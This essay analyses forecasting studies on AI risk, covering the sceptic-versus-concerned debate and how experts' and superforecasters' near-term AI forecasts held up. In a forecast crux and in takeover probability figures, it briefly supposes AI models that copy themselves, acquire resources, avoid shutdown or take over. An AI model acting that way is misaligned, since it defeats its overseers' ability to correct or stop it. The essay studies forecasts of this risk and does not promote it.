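In April and May 2023, FRI ran a much more structured debate between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week study. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, and then through a wider search.

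Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read an introduction to the case for concern and questioned AI risk specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

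The main question was about existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. This is slightly broader than AI extinction in the XPT.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
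| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The movement was small, and little of it clearly came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another entered a higher number only to correct a typo. Even so, the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54%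 to 0.46%.

These results weaken several explanations for the XPT's failure to change minds. The blogger Scott Alexander had suspected that many XPT participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other questions. The 22 participants had one topic, video calls, moderators and many more hours per question, and they still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, so perhaps a deeper understanding was missing. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 did not, but nobody has tried it.

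The way FRI chose the participants limits what the study can show about persuasion. The sceptics had already finished the XPT with forecasts below 1%, so the group excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher. A random sample of superforecasters might have moved more. The study also doesn't test whether people cling to their views when nobody can score their forecasts, because the main question was again about 2100. FRI may also have strengthened team loyalty by dividing people into two camps.

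### What the 22 disagreed about

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median forecast for this was 1% among the sceptics and 25% in the concerned group. If it happened, the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

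Few minds changed partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to be persuaded. If she saw more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, her forecast today would already have to be above 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The participants also didn't say what they would think if several surprising things happened together, which might move them much further than any one of them alone.

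Disagreements about the longer run seem to matter more. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but the sceptics expected it to take centuries longer to displace humans as the main force in the world. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

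The groups nearly agreed that AI probably would not do terrible damage over the next 1,000 years, but quite possibly could. The bad outcomes in that question included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, as well as extinction, so the agreement comes from both a longer period and a broader definition of harm. The longer period probably accounts for much of it, since the groups' medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100.

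Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to views that go beyond AI. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected people to be in a similar position once AI was far more capable than they were. Real-world demonstrations of dangerous AI would move the sceptics more than theoretical arguments, which may be why months of exchanging arguments changed so few minds.

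For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' median forecast would be 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their views on AI risk, and 0.02% if they didn't. The concerned group's would be 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their views, and 32% if they didn't. This could reflect loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that when someone people trust changes their mind, they would take it as a sign of important new evidence. In the XPT, the people arguing for a different number mostly came from the other group.

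## How the experts' near-term AI forecasts have held up

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-run questions now have answers. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 questions (out of 172) that had resolved by mid-2025. They cover weapons and climate technology as well as AI. On four AI questions that the report highlights, the AI experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off.

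Three of the four were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing AI systems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and the AI has to produce the answer itself. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about passages several thousand words long. For each benchmark, participants forecast the highest score any AI system would reach by a set date.

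The fourth question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median AI expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025, when an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit.

On questions like these, participants typically gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark score is 80% and her 95th is 90%. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a score above 80% and a 5% chance of one above 90%. If the best system then scores 85%, halfway between the two, she gave roughly a 15% chance to a result at least that good. For the Olympiad question, the equivalent figure is the probability she gave to a date in 2025 or earlier.

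The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for what actually happened:

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least this good, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many unrelated questions. Both groups were well below that. The headline of a 2025 Vox article, *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*, adds that "they were all wrong". That seems too harsh on the experts, since events with a 20% or 40% chance happen often, but the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold is harder to excuse.

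### Four results or one?

A simple way to compare the groups is to multiply each one's four probabilities together. The experts' product is 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086, or about 0.002. The superforecasters' is about 0.00003, which makes the ratio about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who began with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would now be 98% confident that it was the experts.

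But multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the four results are independent, and they clearly aren't. Largely the same advances in language models led to the Olympiad medal and the higher scores on all three benchmarks.

Suppose, for example, that AI progress will be either fast or slow. Each of four milestones has an 80% chance of being reached if progress is fast and no chance if it is slow. Both groups agree on this, but the experts put the chance of fast progress at 30% and the superforecasters put it at 10%. The experts therefore give each milestone a 24% chance, and the superforecasters give each 8%. If all four milestones are reached, multiplying the ratios for the individual milestones favours the experts by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. The correct ratio is 3 to 1, because the groups disagree only about how likely fast progress is.

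For the real forecasts, the opposite extreme from independence is to assume that Olympiad gold by 2025 always comes with the three benchmark results. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, and the ratio is 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would become about 79% confident in the experts. The true ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65, so the four results favour the experts, but not overwhelmingly.

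### Spending on the largest training run

FRI also asked how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar reports a median of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for experts from all fields, though some accounts give the experts' figure as $65 million. About two-thirds of these experts worked on AI or general existential risk.

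Both medians were far too low. Metaculus users forecast a similar quantity in *Most expensive AI training run by year*, which resolved to $178 million for the first year it covers. This is about five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. The comparison is rough, because the dates and definitions may not match exactly and AI companies rarely publish their costs. But there is also evidence from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the cost was more than $100 million. Even if his figure includes more than the final training run, spending had probably passed both medians for 2024 before participants submitted their last forecasts. They had no way to know this, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

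The experts initially forecast far higher spending than the superforecasters did. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The debate brought the groups closer together, but mostly by moving the experts further from the correct figure.

The teams' reasons for low forecasts were sensible enough at the time. According to Hadshar, one team noted that the cost of the largest training runs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, falling prices for computing power, and a shortage of text to train on. One team expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. But some forecasters expected rich companies to compete harder as AI began to make money, which is roughly what happened. The forecasters with the lowest estimates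 expected the largest run to cost less than $110 million by 2030, which is already wrong, and no more than $200 million by 2050.

Errors like these affect forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. The research group Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. With Epoch's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, the model's median date is 2036. When Hadshar and FRI put in the experts' forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress, the median moved to 2052, and with the superforecasters' forecasts it moved to 2065. Spending growth accounted for the largest part of the difference. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6% to 20% for the experts and 6% to 11% for the superforecasters.

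### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The experts look better on the AI questions than they do overall. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

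The experts' forecasts about climate technology were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

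This suggests that the AI experts may have done better because people who work on a technology generally expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the technology that did. This is only a possibility, since the AI experts and climate experts were different people and two fields are a small sample. But it means that doing better on four AI questions doesn't prove the AI experts had deeper insight into AI.

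Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where judgment can add little. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

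FRI had hoped to use accuracy on short-range forecasts to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, and calls knowing which forecasters predict AI best "a key input for weighting longer-horizon forecasts". FRI's result is discouraging for that idea but doesn't refute it, because FRI's accuracy scores combine questions on AI, hydrogen, weapons and other topics, and so measure general forecasting skill. AI forecasting skill might still correlate with a certain view of the risk, but four closely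 related results are too few to rank individual forecasters on that skill.

### Which group deserves more weight

People began arguing about this as soon as the first results came out in 2023, with Scott Alexander's essay *The Extinction Tournament* as one starting point. If Alexander was right that many participants had too little time to absorb the case for AI extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast deserves less weight than their record on other topics would suggest. A reader of Alexander's blog added that whether to defer to experts depends on the task as well as the person. Passengers trust pilots to land planes because pilots clearly can and do so all the time, but nobody has a comparable record on human extinction.

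Others argued about why superforecasters gave such a low estimate. One commenter would take seriously an AI researcher's predictions about the next language model, but not a prediction that an AI will build nanomachines and take over the planet within a month. On this view, a forecast of extinction depends heavily on politics, war and engineering, and superforecasters know at least as much about politics as AI researchers do. Another commenter pointed out that superforecasters beat CIA analysts, who were experts in geopolitics. Superforecasters are good at combining other people's knowledge, and in the XPT they could read all the same surveys of AI experts.

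The results from 2025 count against that last argument. The superforecasters had access to the experts' views and still did worse on all four AI questions. Some readers of FRI's first report had already suspected groupthink among the superforecasters, partly because of the spending forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%. This is consistent with groupthink but only weak evidence of it, because people also come to agree when they find a good argument.

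More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd has a stake in the question, having argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but also reports having underestimated progress. Because these forecasts are separate from the XPT's, they are some evidence that the experts' advantage on AI was more than luck.

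Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a small team known for its results in forecasting competitions, were also far more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. They gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. One reason to favour the XPT's number is that it comes from 88 people instead of 13. Another is that FRI paid participants for predicting one another's answers. However, Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the question and may know more about AI, though both of these are guesses.

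Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another worried group. Three-quarters of its forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and their forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were mostly close. So people can be very worried about AI and still forecast its progress well. But those who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as those who expected it later, which again suggests that short-range accuracy is weak evidence of who is right in the long run.

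Early evidence was always more likely to count against the sceptics, even if they are right about the danger. A sceptic who expects slow progress can be proved wrong within three years, as several were, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 cannot be proved wrong until then. A few uneventful years would hardly count against such a forecast, because the AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.35% chance. If 2030 passes without one, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.01% over the experts' figure by just 1.003 to 1.

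AI has progressed faster than the superforecasters expected, which is a good reason to raise their risk estimate, but probably not to the experts' 3%. Even when the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. The rest of the gap is about what happens after AGI arrives. The resolved questions justify trusting the AI experts more on the speed of AI progress, but they don't test either group's forecasts of whether advanced AI will kill people.

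### Questions due in 2030

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts from all fields | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
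| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

Only five AI experts answered, so their 9% is a rough figure. Other forecasters thought short timelines were much more likely. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, which it defined as a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. As of December 2026, the superforecasters' 1% looks too low given the progress that Todd describes. But the question depends on the judgment of one philosopher, Bostrom, who could decide that an impressive system still isn't general enough, or avoid the label altogether.

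If Bostrom affirms it by 2030, the result will favour the AI experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought this was far more likely.

The question on advanced AI requires a single system to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The median for the nine AI experts who answered was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100.

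As of December 2026, leading models can clearly do the question-answering and the programming. The other two requirements may take longer to settle, partly because companies have little reason to test them. In 2022, one XPT team predicted that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities, and that proving it could win at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be a priority. The question could therefore stay open for years after AI systems become capable enough, which would make the superforecasters' late date look more accurate than it was.

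FRI will also score forecasts of US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and labour force participation in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. The labour question may be the most useful of these for the dispute about AI risk. The sceptics in the later 22-person study expected slow change, which is compatible with high benchmark scores. A large fall in participation caused by AI would count against their view, although ageing populations and recessions can also reduce participation.
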